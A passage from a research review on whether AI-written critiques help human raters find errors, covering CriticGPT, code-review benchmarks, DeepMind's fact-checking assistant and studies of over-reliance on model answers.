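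This is weak evidence for the helpfulness measure. People's critiques had a higher helpfulness rate than the model's, and they also produced the clearer benefit for raters. But one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the difference between them isn't significant. The team also ran this experiment early in the project, perhaps with a weaker model than the one it used later.

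The reference judgement comes from five people without help, who will tend to choose the flawed answer if the flaw is one that most people overlook. A rater who spots that flaw with a critic's help will then count as wrong. Critiques written by people probably concentrate on flaws that people notice, so this standard favours human critiques. A critic that was unusually good at finding what people miss could lower raters' measured accuracy.

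Even with a perfect standard, a critic that helps raters list flaws may not help them choose the better answer. The study's severity scale has four levels, each about twice as serious as the one below, so a minor flaw might count as 1 and a critical flaw as 8. Suppose answer X has one critical flaw that raters notice alone, and answer Y has three minor flaws that they miss. Without help, raters correctly choose Y. A critic that reveals the three minor flaws raises the number of flaws caught from one to all four. Raters who weigh the flaws by severity still choose Y, because 8 is more than 3, but raters who merely count them switch to X. To improve the choice, a critic has to reveal something serious enough to reverse a wrong preference.

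The ratings for the Birkin summaries show a similar pattern. Without the critic's help, the honest answer got 7 out of 7 and the misleading one got 5. With help, they got 5 and 3. The critic exposed the silver bus in the misleading answer, but the rater of the honest answer also adopted one of the critic's complaints, so the gap stayed at two points. Each rating came from a different person, so this is only an illustration. But the study's design makes such cases likely, because the model had to critique even perfect answers.

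People may also not base their overall judgement on the flaws they find. In *Critical or Compliant?*, participants' trust in the model's reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with its verdict than on whether they had found an error. Comparison is harder for models too. *CriticEval* (2024) reports an average grade of 4.58 for critiques that compare two answers, against 4.89 for critiques of one answer, and attributes the difference to the need to analyse both answers accurately. A benchmark that scores critiques of single answers is therefore probably a better guide to how many flaws raters will list than to which answer they will choose.

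### Detecting a flaw and stating it

A model may assign a high probability to an answer being flawed and still fail to write a critique that identifies the flaw. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by having a model write two answers to each question and choosing between them in two ways. In the detection method, the model estimated the probability that each answer contained a flaw, and the team kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the critique method, described above, they kept the answer whose critique a person had rated less severe.

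On summaries, detection led to better choices than critiques did, and the difference did not shrink as models got larger. Saunders and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have relevant knowledge that does not appear in their critiques. They also mention a less interesting explanation, that a detector can use clues unrelated to any particular flaw. For example, it might recognise a careless writer's style and mark the answer down without finding anything wrong with it.

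The critique method had its own advantage, because a person checked every critique. Critiques did better than detection on two of the four artificial tasks, addition and multiple-choice reading questions, and worse on a logic puzzle. The gap seems to depend on the task, and the team expected it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

In another test, on the pairs of honest and misleading summaries, the detector's estimate identified the honest summary more accurately than the best critique's helpfulness score did, even when the model had many critiques to choose from. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness score may be higher for nitpicks than for serious flaws. The critique correcting "principals" scored 0.73, while a critique that exposed a planted error in another summary scored 0.57. A score like this predicts whether a person will agree with a critique, not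 whether the critique should change their mind about the summary.

A benchmark that scores only the verdict does not measure this gap. Its score includes flaws that the critic detects but never states, whereas m should count only flaws that the critic states well enough for a rater to check.

Recent work on hardware code indicates how large the difference can be. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and faulty circuit designs and audited the explanation for every correct report of a fault. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the real defect in only 41%. For a rater who relies on the explanation, 41% is the more relevant figure. Across all 12 models, however, the explanation identified the real defect for 94% of correct flags, and the strongest models almost always explained their verdicts correctly. For those models, a detection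 score would have been a good substitute for a score based on explanations, at least on short pieces of code with a definite fault.

The difference may be larger on open-ended answers, where there is often no single defect to name. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled eight judgements for each of about 12,000 comparisons between two answers, many of them open-ended. They used an automated scorer to check whether the claims in each justification were sound, covered the important differences and supported the verdict. From comparisons where all eight verdicts were correct, they collected about 3,000 pairs of judgements whose justifications clearly differed in quality. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would give both judgements in each pair full marks, even though one would leave a rater with much less to check.

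## CriticGPT and the detection of bugs in code

OpenAI's next critic worked on code, where people can check a claimed flaw more easily than in a summary because a program usually either has the bug or doesn't. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on ChatGPT's answers to Python programming questions. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the study is still relevant because the researchers scored several critics on known bugs and also gave one of them to people.

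### Inserted bugs and the score built on them

To create the known bugs, contractors from the pool that labels training data for ChatGPT each took a program ChatGPT had written, added a subtle bug, and described it as if they had found it in a review. In the paper's example, the original program makes n separate empty lists. The edited one makes a single list and refers to it n times, so an item added through one reference appears in all of them. The faulty line is shorter than the original and doesn't look odd.

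Contractors could query a critic while they worked, and the team asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this check, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both researchers and models to find. It also biased the set towards bugs that fooled ChatGPT or an early CriticGPT.

The project's main score is critique-bug inclusion. A contractor sees the program, a description of the inserted bug, and four anonymous critiques, and rates whether each critique points out that bug, from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). The score measures recall on errors whose location is known. On the same form, the contractor also records whether each critique missed any clear and severe problem (the paper's measure of comprehensiveness), whether it contains at least one nitpick or fake problem, how concise it is, and how good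 it is compared with the other three.

Critique-bug inclusion measures only whether a critique mentions a particular bug, so a critic can raise its score by making more claims. Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, and that the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

Relying on the score was still reasonable, because contractors agreed far more often on whether a critique included the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, nitpicked or invented a problem. When they compared two critiques of ordinary low-rated code, with no described bug to refer to, they often disagreed about which was better. Inserting a bug gives a benchmark a question that people can answer consistently. But invented problems waste raters' time, and contractors had trouble agreeing on them even with a description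 of the real bug. Raters without that description probably find them even harder to recognise.

Contractors also wrote critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program, but they caught far fewer inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ChatGPT. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time on this set. McAleese and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to people writing fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. In the rater formula, h was low, so a critic had a lot of room to help.

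### Choosing how much to claim

The team trained a reward model on these ratings to predict how highly a contractor would rank a critique, then used reinforcement learning to get CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored well. The resulting critic was rather cautious, making few false claims but also finding fewer real bugs. To produce longer critiques without retraining, the team added a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search.

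The search starts by forcing the critic to quote a passage of the program, which commits it to commenting on that passage. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each of those to quote another passage. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × (2 × 4) = 28 candidate critiques. The search then picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

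A larger length modifier favours critiques that comment on more passages. The team tried four values, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments per critique, and used the one that averaged four comments by default. Longer critiques were more comprehensive but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs.

One of the published samples shows how a longer critique can make more work for its reader. ChatGPT had written a program that should open files only from a particular folder. CriticGPT correctly objected that the program checks only how the file's path begins, so a folder with a similar name would pass. It also complained that the program opens files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues say the critique overstates the severity of these other issues. The critique would get full marks on critique-bug inclusion for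 catching the folder problem, but a rater would still have to work out that the other issues hardly matter.

A single model can produce critics with quite different recall and precision, depending on its settings, and a benchmark that scored recall alone would always rank the wordiest critic highest. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would help annotators most. They wanted to collect separate training data with each setting, but this was too expensive.

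### People editing the critic's draft

In the team experiment, contractors wrote critiques with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They could keep, edit or delete these comments and add their own. Other contractors then compared these critiques with ones that people had written unaided.

On natural bugs, raters preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT over those by unaided people 60.4% of the time. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%, about one standard error either way. A 95% interval would be roughly 56% to 65%, so the preference is unlikely to be chance. Raters preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone over those by unaided people 62.8% of the time, with an interval of 60.5% to 65.1%. Adding a person to CriticGPT therefore brought no visible gain in overall preference.

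Teams of a person and CriticGPT wrote comprehensive critiques more often than people alone, on both inserted and natural bugs, but no more often than CriticGPT alone. They made fewer false claims and nitpicks than CriticGPT, though more than people alone. No setting of CriticGPT's length modifier produced critiques as comprehensive as the teams' with as few spurious claims. The person mostly improved precision, which critique-bug inclusion doesn't measure.

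The way contractors used the draft helps explain this. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added one. When people mainly edit a draft, they tend to miss the bugs that the critic missed, even ones they would have found alone. This changes what a benchmark needs to measure. Suppose raters only edit the drafts of the two hypothetical critics from earlier, where A found 80 of 100 errors and B found 60. If they accept 90% of valid critiques, as before, they end up with 72 errors using A and 54 using B. B helped more when raters searched for errors themselves first, but it now leaves them with fewer than the 60 they caught alone.

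In this extreme case, the critic's overall recall determines the result, and m, its recall on the errors raters miss, matters no more than its recall on other errors. Recall scores from a benchmark should therefore predict uplift better when people start from a critic's draft than when they read its critique after their own review. This is an inference from how contractors behaved. The team experiment used only CriticGPT, so it couldn't show whether a critic with a higher score helps people more.

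The outcome was also a critique, which other contractors graded, but training data requires a rating of the program. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better ratings. They note that this could fail if a critic introduces consistent biases of its own into the labels.

### Where scores failed to carry over

The paper contains three results in which a good score on one test poorly predicted the score on another. The most direct concerns inserted bugs and natural bugs, the latter taken from ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down while pointing out a clear problem. The team plotted each model's critique-bug inclusion on inserted bugs against its rate of comprehensive critiques on natural ones. CriticGPT without the search did relatively better on inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. It had learned to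 leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

The score did fail to generalise here, but not completely. The production version of ChatGPT had much more training than CriticGPT. Compared with a version that had a more similar amount, CriticGPT without the search had higher recall and precision on natural bugs, and adding the search generally helped on both sets of bugs. The plot also uses a different measure for each set, since comprehensiveness covers every severe problem and critique-bug inclusion covers only one.

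Neither set contains the errors that matter most for uplift, which are natural bugs that raters overlook. The natural bugs were collected because a person had already caught them, so they provide little evidence about m. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average, so they are closer to the errors raters miss, but contractors invented them.

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues test critics on a task with a definite right answer. They collected pairs of programs for difficult programming-contest problems, where one program passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running any code, and some of them saw a critique of each program. Those who saw critiques did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2022 summary study, model-written critiques also gave no clear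 benefit to raters choosing between two answers.

The probable reason is that the critic couldn't find the bugs. To get pairs hard enough to challenge people, the team had to sample ChatGPT many times, while the critic had one attempt at each program. It was an early model and didn't use the search. This critic would presumably have scored low on a benchmark of similarly hard programs, and that score would have predicted the disappointing result. Performance on easier bugs didn't carry over to harder ones, which is a reason to match a benchmark's difficulty to the intended work. The result doesn't show that raters ignored good critiques.

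The third result is that critics' performance was not especially well predicted by the scores of discriminators, models the team trained to judge whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Detection had worked better than critiques in the summary study, so either method can evidently outperform the other. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because a critic can list four possible problems and get credit if one is the inserted bug, whereas a discriminator must give a single judgment on the whole program.

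### Second looks at "flawless" answers

One experiment suggests, by contrast, that a critic's skill can carry over to new kinds of work. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large share of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not about code, although almost all of the critic's training was. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time.

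The two percentages describe different groups of answers, so they don't show a fourfold increase in the rate of catching errors. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover "flawless" answers in general. Suppose 60 of 1,000 such answers have a serious flaw that any second rater would notice. If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60, second raters will mark down 24% of the flagged answers even if they never read the critiques. The critic would have been useful for choosing which answers to check again, without helping anyone to see a flaw.

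Real critics don't flag every bad answer, and second raters would probably have missed some of the flaws. But McAleese and colleagues don't report what share of answers the critic flagged, so we can't separate the two effects. There was also no independent record of the flaws, so we don't know how many contractors accepted a persuasive but mistaken claim. Giving a second group the same flagged answers without the critiques would have resolved most of these uncertainties.

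The team also tried starting their checks with the answers whose critiques got the highest reward-model scores. This raised the chance of finding a problem and lowered the rate of invented problems. The result holds outside code and is modest evidence that a score can pick out useful critiques. But it compares critiques from only one critic, so it doesn't show whether scores would rank several critics correctly.

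### Developers who stopped searching

A later experiment with professional developers measured the catch rate directly. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) inserted 48 issues, from logic bugs to duplicated code and misleading documentation, into 12 small programs. They analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, divided equally among three conditions. Developers worked from scratch, started from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or started from a review that listed every inserted issue. The researchers wrote this last review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatic.

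| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every inserted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted issues in the supplied review | – | 42% on average | 100% |
| Inserted issues in the developer's final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's review produced no uplift, even though developers kept an average of 89% of the issues it raised. If they had searched as thoroughly as the unaided group and also kept 89% of the inserted issues that ChatGPT found, they would have caught about 50% + 50% × 0.42 × 0.89, or 69%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that ChatGPT's misses were unrelated to theirs and mixes medians with averages. The developers seem to have searched less. Those given a review concentrated on the lines it mentioned and found few inserted issues that ChatGPT had missed. In the rater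 formula, this corresponds to a large d, the share of their own catches that raters give up.

The extra issues that ChatGPT reported were often minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, averaging 2.2 for the inserted issues, 1.8 for the extra issues that unaided reviewers found, and 1.6 for ChatGPT's extra issues. A benchmark that counts valid comments would score all of these equally.

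Tufano and colleagues warn that their study may be too small, and it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Their regression puts the effect of ChatGPT's review close to zero, but the standard error is large enough that the review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding an issue. A developer who finds 50% of issues alone might find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with the review. The extra time wasn't statistically significant either.

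The third condition matters more for predictive validity. Supplying a review with 42% recall gave no measurable improvement, while supplying one with perfect recall raised the result by about 50 points. Among the code studies, this comes closest to giving people critics of different quality and measuring the catch rate with each. The results are consistent with higher recall helping more, at least when the gap is very wide. But the perfect review also had perfect precision and listed fewer issues, an average of four against 8.8 in ChatGPT's, so recall wasn't the only difference. We can also infer little from this about whether a critic with 70% recall would help more than one with 60%.

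### Recall on the bugs that reviewers missed

Models have become much better at reviewing code since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from real bugs in the history of software projects. In each of its 1,000 public tasks, a model reviews a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program, without being told that it contains a bug. The bug counts as caught if one of the model's first five comments identifies it. The best result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in five months of 2026.

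Human reviewers caught half of the public bugs before the change went into the program. The other half got past them and were reported later. Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the first kind and 64.2% of the second. The second figure is close to a direct measurement of m on natural errors, and it is lower than the overall score, as the safety judgements discussed earlier would suggest. It isn't exact, because it excludes bugs that remain undiscovered and the two kinds of bug may differ in ways unrelated to how hard they are to see. But it shows that benchmark designers can report m separately if they record which errors people missed.

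The same agents scored lower, by up to 25.5%, on the benchmark's 800 tasks from a company's private code. One reason is that more of those bugs could be recognised only with knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines. CRBugBench involved no human users, so it did not test whether developers would accept the correct comments or keep searching after reading them.

### Comments that developers act on

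Studies of deployed reviewers do involve users, and most count how often developers act on a comment. The rates vary so much that they can hardly all measure the same thing. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that developers on GitHub addressed 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool, compared with 60% of human comments. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved, but changes also took longer to complete and developers complained of faulty and irrelevant comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate near 40% for a Google tool that checks code against written guidelines.

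Some of this spread comes from what each study counts. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault are separate events. A developer can mark a comment as resolved without fixing anything. Acceptance rates also vary with the kind of comment. In a six-week trial of a tool called RevMate, described in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reviewers accepted about 18% of comments on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) but about 5% of comments on how the code functions. Like the OpenAI figure discussed earlier, these rates can't show whether the rejected comments were wrong.

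A tool's developers can also change the rate by adjusting how much the tool reports. One example is OpenAI's later code reviewer, whose developers include one of CriticGPT's. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer can read the whole project and run code, which improved both recall and precision. When they gave GPT-5 only the changed lines and a default prompt, it found numerous important problems but raised many false alarms, and they trained the deployed reviewer to be more selective. In a talk on the system, they say that the simplest way to control how much a model reports is to change its instructions, and that the same model reports far more when asked for every possible issue than when asked only for serious bugs it is sure about.

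The length modifier controlled this trade-off in CriticGPT, and here OpenAI favoured precision. *CR-Bench* gives some support to OpenAI's worry about noisy tools, reporting that agents designed to find every hidden issue can have a low ratio of useful comments to noise. A model's benchmark score under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs under another.

Developers may still stop searching for bugs themselves when a reviewer is tuned for precision. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They have seen fewer changes that later needed bug fixes, which is encouraging, but they had no comparison group. Developers changed the code after 53% of comments on human-written changes and 46% of comments on changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer and the agent are the same underlying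 model, so they might share blind spots. The small gap isn't strong evidence that they do, but these rates can't reflect flaws that both miss, because those flaws produce no comments.

### Benchmark rankings against developers' choices

*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a fixed benchmark predicts what users do with a critic. It ranks the same 11 review tools twice, once on 50 pull requests in which experts had labelled 136 issues, and once on ordinary GitHub activity, where a language model judged whether developers had acted on each tool's comments. In the second ranking, precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that developers acted on, and recall is the share of fixed issues that the tool had raised.

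| Measure used for ranking | Rank correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 |
| Ratio of precision to recall | 0.60 |
| F1 | −0.05 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The precision rankings agreed fairly well, although with only 11 tools the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.94. The F1 rankings didn't agree, so a team that picked a tool by its F1 on the fixed set would have learned almost nothing about its F1 in use.

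Zhang and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Both tests penalise comments that nobody values, but they count misses differently. The experts tried to list every issue, while developers fix only what matters to them. The expert list was also incomplete, since in 41 cases it left out a concern that at least three tools had raised. These omissions would make a tool's precision look too low and its recall too high.

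A developer who acts on a comment hasn't necessarily been helped by it, since they may have known about the problem already or may be following a mistaken suggestion. Recall in use also leaves out problems that both the developer and the tool overlooked, so it doesn't measure how many errors remain. As a partial check, experts judged 150 comments without seeing how developers had responded. They considered 60.7% of the comments to be about real issues, and the tools whose comments they judged more accurate tended to have higher precision in use (again with a rank correlation of 0.69). Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks. They disclose this, but an independent replication would be welcome.

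Scores tracked changes within a tool better. Zhang and colleagues found five sudden shifts in a tool's F1 in use for which they also had results on the fixed set from before and after. In all five, F1 on the fixed set moved in the same direction as F1 in use, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Five cases are few, but comparisons within a tool are plausibly easier, because an update leaves the tool's users and typical projects much as they were, while two rival tools may differ in both. A higher F1 on the fixed set may therefore be better evidence that a new version improves on the old one than that one company's tool is more useful than another's.

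## Fact-checking and question answering with a fallible assistant

The code-review experiment gave developers reviews of different quality. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, by Jain and colleagues, instead used one assistant and varied how much of its output raters saw. Because the assistant's standalone score was fixed, any real difference in how much it helped had to come from the display or the raters.

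The assistants in this section are not all critics. DeepMind's assistant is the closest to one because it checks another model's sentences and explains its verdicts, but it also gives verdicts on sentences it considers sound. In the other experiments, the model mostly answers a question itself, and a person decides whether to believe it. These studies are still relevant because a rater with a critic makes much the same decision about whether to accept a claim from a model that is sometimes wrong.

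### One assistant and nine displays

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority view counted as the right answer. The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects verbatim quotes as evidence, writes its reasoning about each claim, and gives a verdict on the sentence. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

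The assistant beat unaided raters over the whole set but did much worse where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these 280 sentences to the raters and accepting the assistant's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy from the assistant's 87.7% to 89.3%. The 89.3% may be slightly too high, because the team chose the cut-off on the same data.

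The main test of assistance used these 280 sentences, on which the assistant was less accurate than the raters it was helping. There were ten groups of about 72 raters. Nine each saw a different selection from the assistant's output, and the tenth worked unaided. One group saw only the search results, and another saw everything, including the reasoning, the verdicts and the confidence score. A third saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

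The only display that produced a statistically significant gain showed raters the search results and the selected evidence, but not the assistant's reasoning or verdict. Raters who saw it were right 73.3% of the time (p = .023). The paper gives the accuracy of unaided raters as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another. The lower figure fits the detailed breakdown better, and it makes the gain 6 points rather than 4. Raters were right 68.7% of the time with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate display, neither clearly different from having no help. The six displays that included reasoning, verdicts or confidence produced small gains that could easily be due to chance.

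The result for evidence is fairly weak. With nine comparisons against one baseline, chance alone could produce at least one p-value as low as .023 up to about one time in five. Evidence was significantly better than debate and than verdicts shown with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays. Every kind of help also made raters slower, and the displays built around search results and evidence were among the slowest.

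Still, a benchmark that scored the assistant's verdicts would give all nine displays the same 60.5%, while the raters' accuracy ranged from 64.9% to 73.3%. That 8.4-point range is larger than the gap in accuracy between the unaided raters and the assistant. A developer would have helped these raters more by choosing the right display than by modestly improving the model.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

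The averages obscure two opposite effects: over-reliance, where people follow the assistant when it is wrong and do worse than they would without it, and under-reliance, where they ignore it when it is right. Jain and colleagues measured both by splitting the 280 sentences according to whether the assistant's verdict was correct. They applied the same split to the groups that never saw the verdict.

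| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the assistant was right | When the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Showing reasoning and verdicts helped raters a great deal when the assistant was right but misled them badly when it was wrong, even though they had read several warnings that it could be mistaken. Adding the confidence score made little difference. Showing the verdict and confidence score without reasoning also caused statistically significant over-reliance, while the effect of the verdict alone fell just short of significance.

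Raters relied too little on the assistant with every display. Of the sentences the assistant judged correctly, unaided raters got 28.7% wrong, and copying the assistant would have removed all of those mistakes. Showing reasoning and verdicts removed about half of them, and showing evidence removed a little over a quarter. These shares are similar to *a*, the acceptance rate in the rater formula, but they are net changes between different groups of raters.

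Raters given a debate or search results alone were no more accurate than the unaided group when the assistant was right, and no less accurate when it was wrong. They may have ignored the help. The debate display was twice as long as any other, which may have discouraged raters from reading it. A lack of over-reliance is therefore little reason to recommend an assistant unless it also helps when it is right.

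Evidence did both, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may have been useful even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. If so, the split by verdict is slightly misleading, because raters who saw a wrong verdict were sometimes following good information. This suggests designing critics to quote the passage or source that conflicts with the answer, so that readers can reach a different conclusion from the critic's.

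The best display should also depend on how often the assistant is right. If raters kept responding at the rates in the table, showing evidence would work best when the assistant was right on fewer than about 74% of items, and showing reasoning with verdicts would work best above that. The study gives some support to this, because some of the fuller displays did better than evidence on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But on those sentences, the assistant alone was more accurate than raters were with or without its help, so there was little reason to ask them.

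An ordinary critique is more like the third row of the table than the second. It says that something is wrong and gives reasons. Benchmarks that grade the text of a critique usually reward it for doing this clearly. Clear reasons should make raters more likely to accept valid critiques, but they may also make raters more likely to accept false ones.

### The same assistant with practised raters

Jain and colleagues later ran more experiments with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, it was 74.1%, higher than the 73.3% that raters had reached with the best display in the earlier experiments.

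The same assistant no longer helped. Evidence made no significant difference. Raters who saw the full output, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than the unaided group (p = .004). Without the confidence score, the loss was smaller and not statistically significant. In the rater formula, *h* had gone up, so the assistant had fewer mistakes to correct and more correct ratings it could make wrong.

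Between the two waves, the team also ran a larger experiment with evidence alone. Using the majority vote of those raters on the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the vote of unaided raters. This is the study's most encouraging result, but the unaided raters came from the first wave, and anyone who had taken part before could join the assisted group, so practice may account for some of the gain. In the later wave, where both groups worked at the same time, overall accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without.

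Paying for accuracy had a similar but weaker effect. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the assistant got wrong, the bonus seemed to improve unaided accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant gain. With the bonus, evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly (72.4% against 68.9%). The bonus also didn't stop raters from over-relying on displayed verdicts.

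Developers usually collect training data from people who do the same task for weeks, so the later wave is arguably the better guide to practice. A 6-point uplift among newcomers could fall to zero or turn negative a few months later, even if the critic and its benchmark score stay the same. An assisted-rating study that recruits new participants for an hour each will not detect this change.

### Copying the assistant as a baseline

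Comparing assisted raters with unaided ones leaves out a third option, accepting whatever the assistant concludes. The accuracy of this option is the deference baseline. For a model that gives verdicts, it equals the model's standalone score. On the 280 hard sentences, the baseline was low (60.5%), and assisted raters beat it easily. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the baseline was higher than the participants' own accuracy, and they failed to beat it even with assistance.

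The first of their two studies recruited 192 participants online. Each answered four two-choice questions covering contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, the same subjects as the CELS arguments in FindTheFlaws. Participants gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat window, and then gave a final answer. The team chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three of each participant's four. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

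Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it. This is a large uplift by the usual measure, but they would have scored significantly higher, at 75%, by copying the model's direct answers (p = .007). They fell short of this although the instructions included tips for detecting the model's errors, such as resetting the chat and rephrasing the question.

Recchia and colleagues report that participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they reached the wrong answer in about 103 of the 576 cases where the model was right. They therefore corrected 38% of the model's errors but rejected about 18% of its correct answers. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, the participants were less accurate than the model overall. Relying on them would be better than copying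 the model only if accepting one of its wrong answers did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

In 20 of those 72 corrections, the model gave the right answer during the chat, despite having been wrong when the team first asked, so these were not the participants' doing. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. That takes skill, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it depends on the model being inconsistent. Participants would have no contradictions to find if the model were wrong in the same way every time.

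### Arguments for both answers

Half the participants in the first study read two arguments by the model before the chat, one for each answer. The argument against the model's preferred answer works much like a critique. It appears for every question, so it resembles the output of a critic that objects to every answer, with perfect recall and objections that are right one time in four.

This group reached 73%, compared with 69% for those who saw no arguments. The two groups' improvements did not differ significantly (p = .43). When the model's direct answer was wrong, however, participants who saw both arguments were right significantly more often (p < .001). They also shifted less towards the model's answer, whether or not it was right. The team had not planned these comparisons, so they need repeating, but they suggest that an opposing argument reduces over-reliance even when most such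 arguments are mistaken.

Participants who saw the arguments stated less accurate probabilities overall than the group without arguments. Recchia and colleagues think this is because the group without arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right. The same arguments might have looked much more useful on a set where the model was wrong half the time.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

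Several possible explanations for the first study's result don't apply to the second. Its 106 participants were freelancers who had done well on a trial task, and they earned $17.50 for each of 48 questions. For every question, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, which were right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

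The list was meant to do part of a critic's job by directing attention to claims that might be wrong. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by one word. The first two items on the list were sensible suggestions to look up exactly what each of the two words means. But experts judged that only about 40% of all the items were likely to help a non-expert.

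People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it, a difference that could be chance (p = .19). In the first of two waves, those with the list did significantly worse (72% against 74%). The second wave added a bonus of $15 per correct answer and loosened the time rules, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants spent about 1,700 hours on research in total and were no more accurate than if they had accepted GPT-4's answers immediately.

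Ten further people researched the same questions without help from a model. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores were far more spread out. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people outside the randomised trial can't support a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if seeing the model's answer pulls both weak and strong researchers towards the model's accuracy. If so, the average uplift was near zero because gains among weaker researchers offset losses among stronger ones.

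Participants also assigned GPT-4's answer a higher probability after their research than before it, including when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits existing beliefs. Someone who checks five claims in a mistaken explanation and finds four true may be reassured, even though the answer depends on the fifth.

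A critic might counter this by naming the fifth claim. The list of points to check rarely did so, because it was written to cover the answer generally, not to identify a particular error. The result is therefore weak evidence against critics, but better evidence that time, money and a search engine are not enough for people to find a model's mistakes.

### How much the raters already knew

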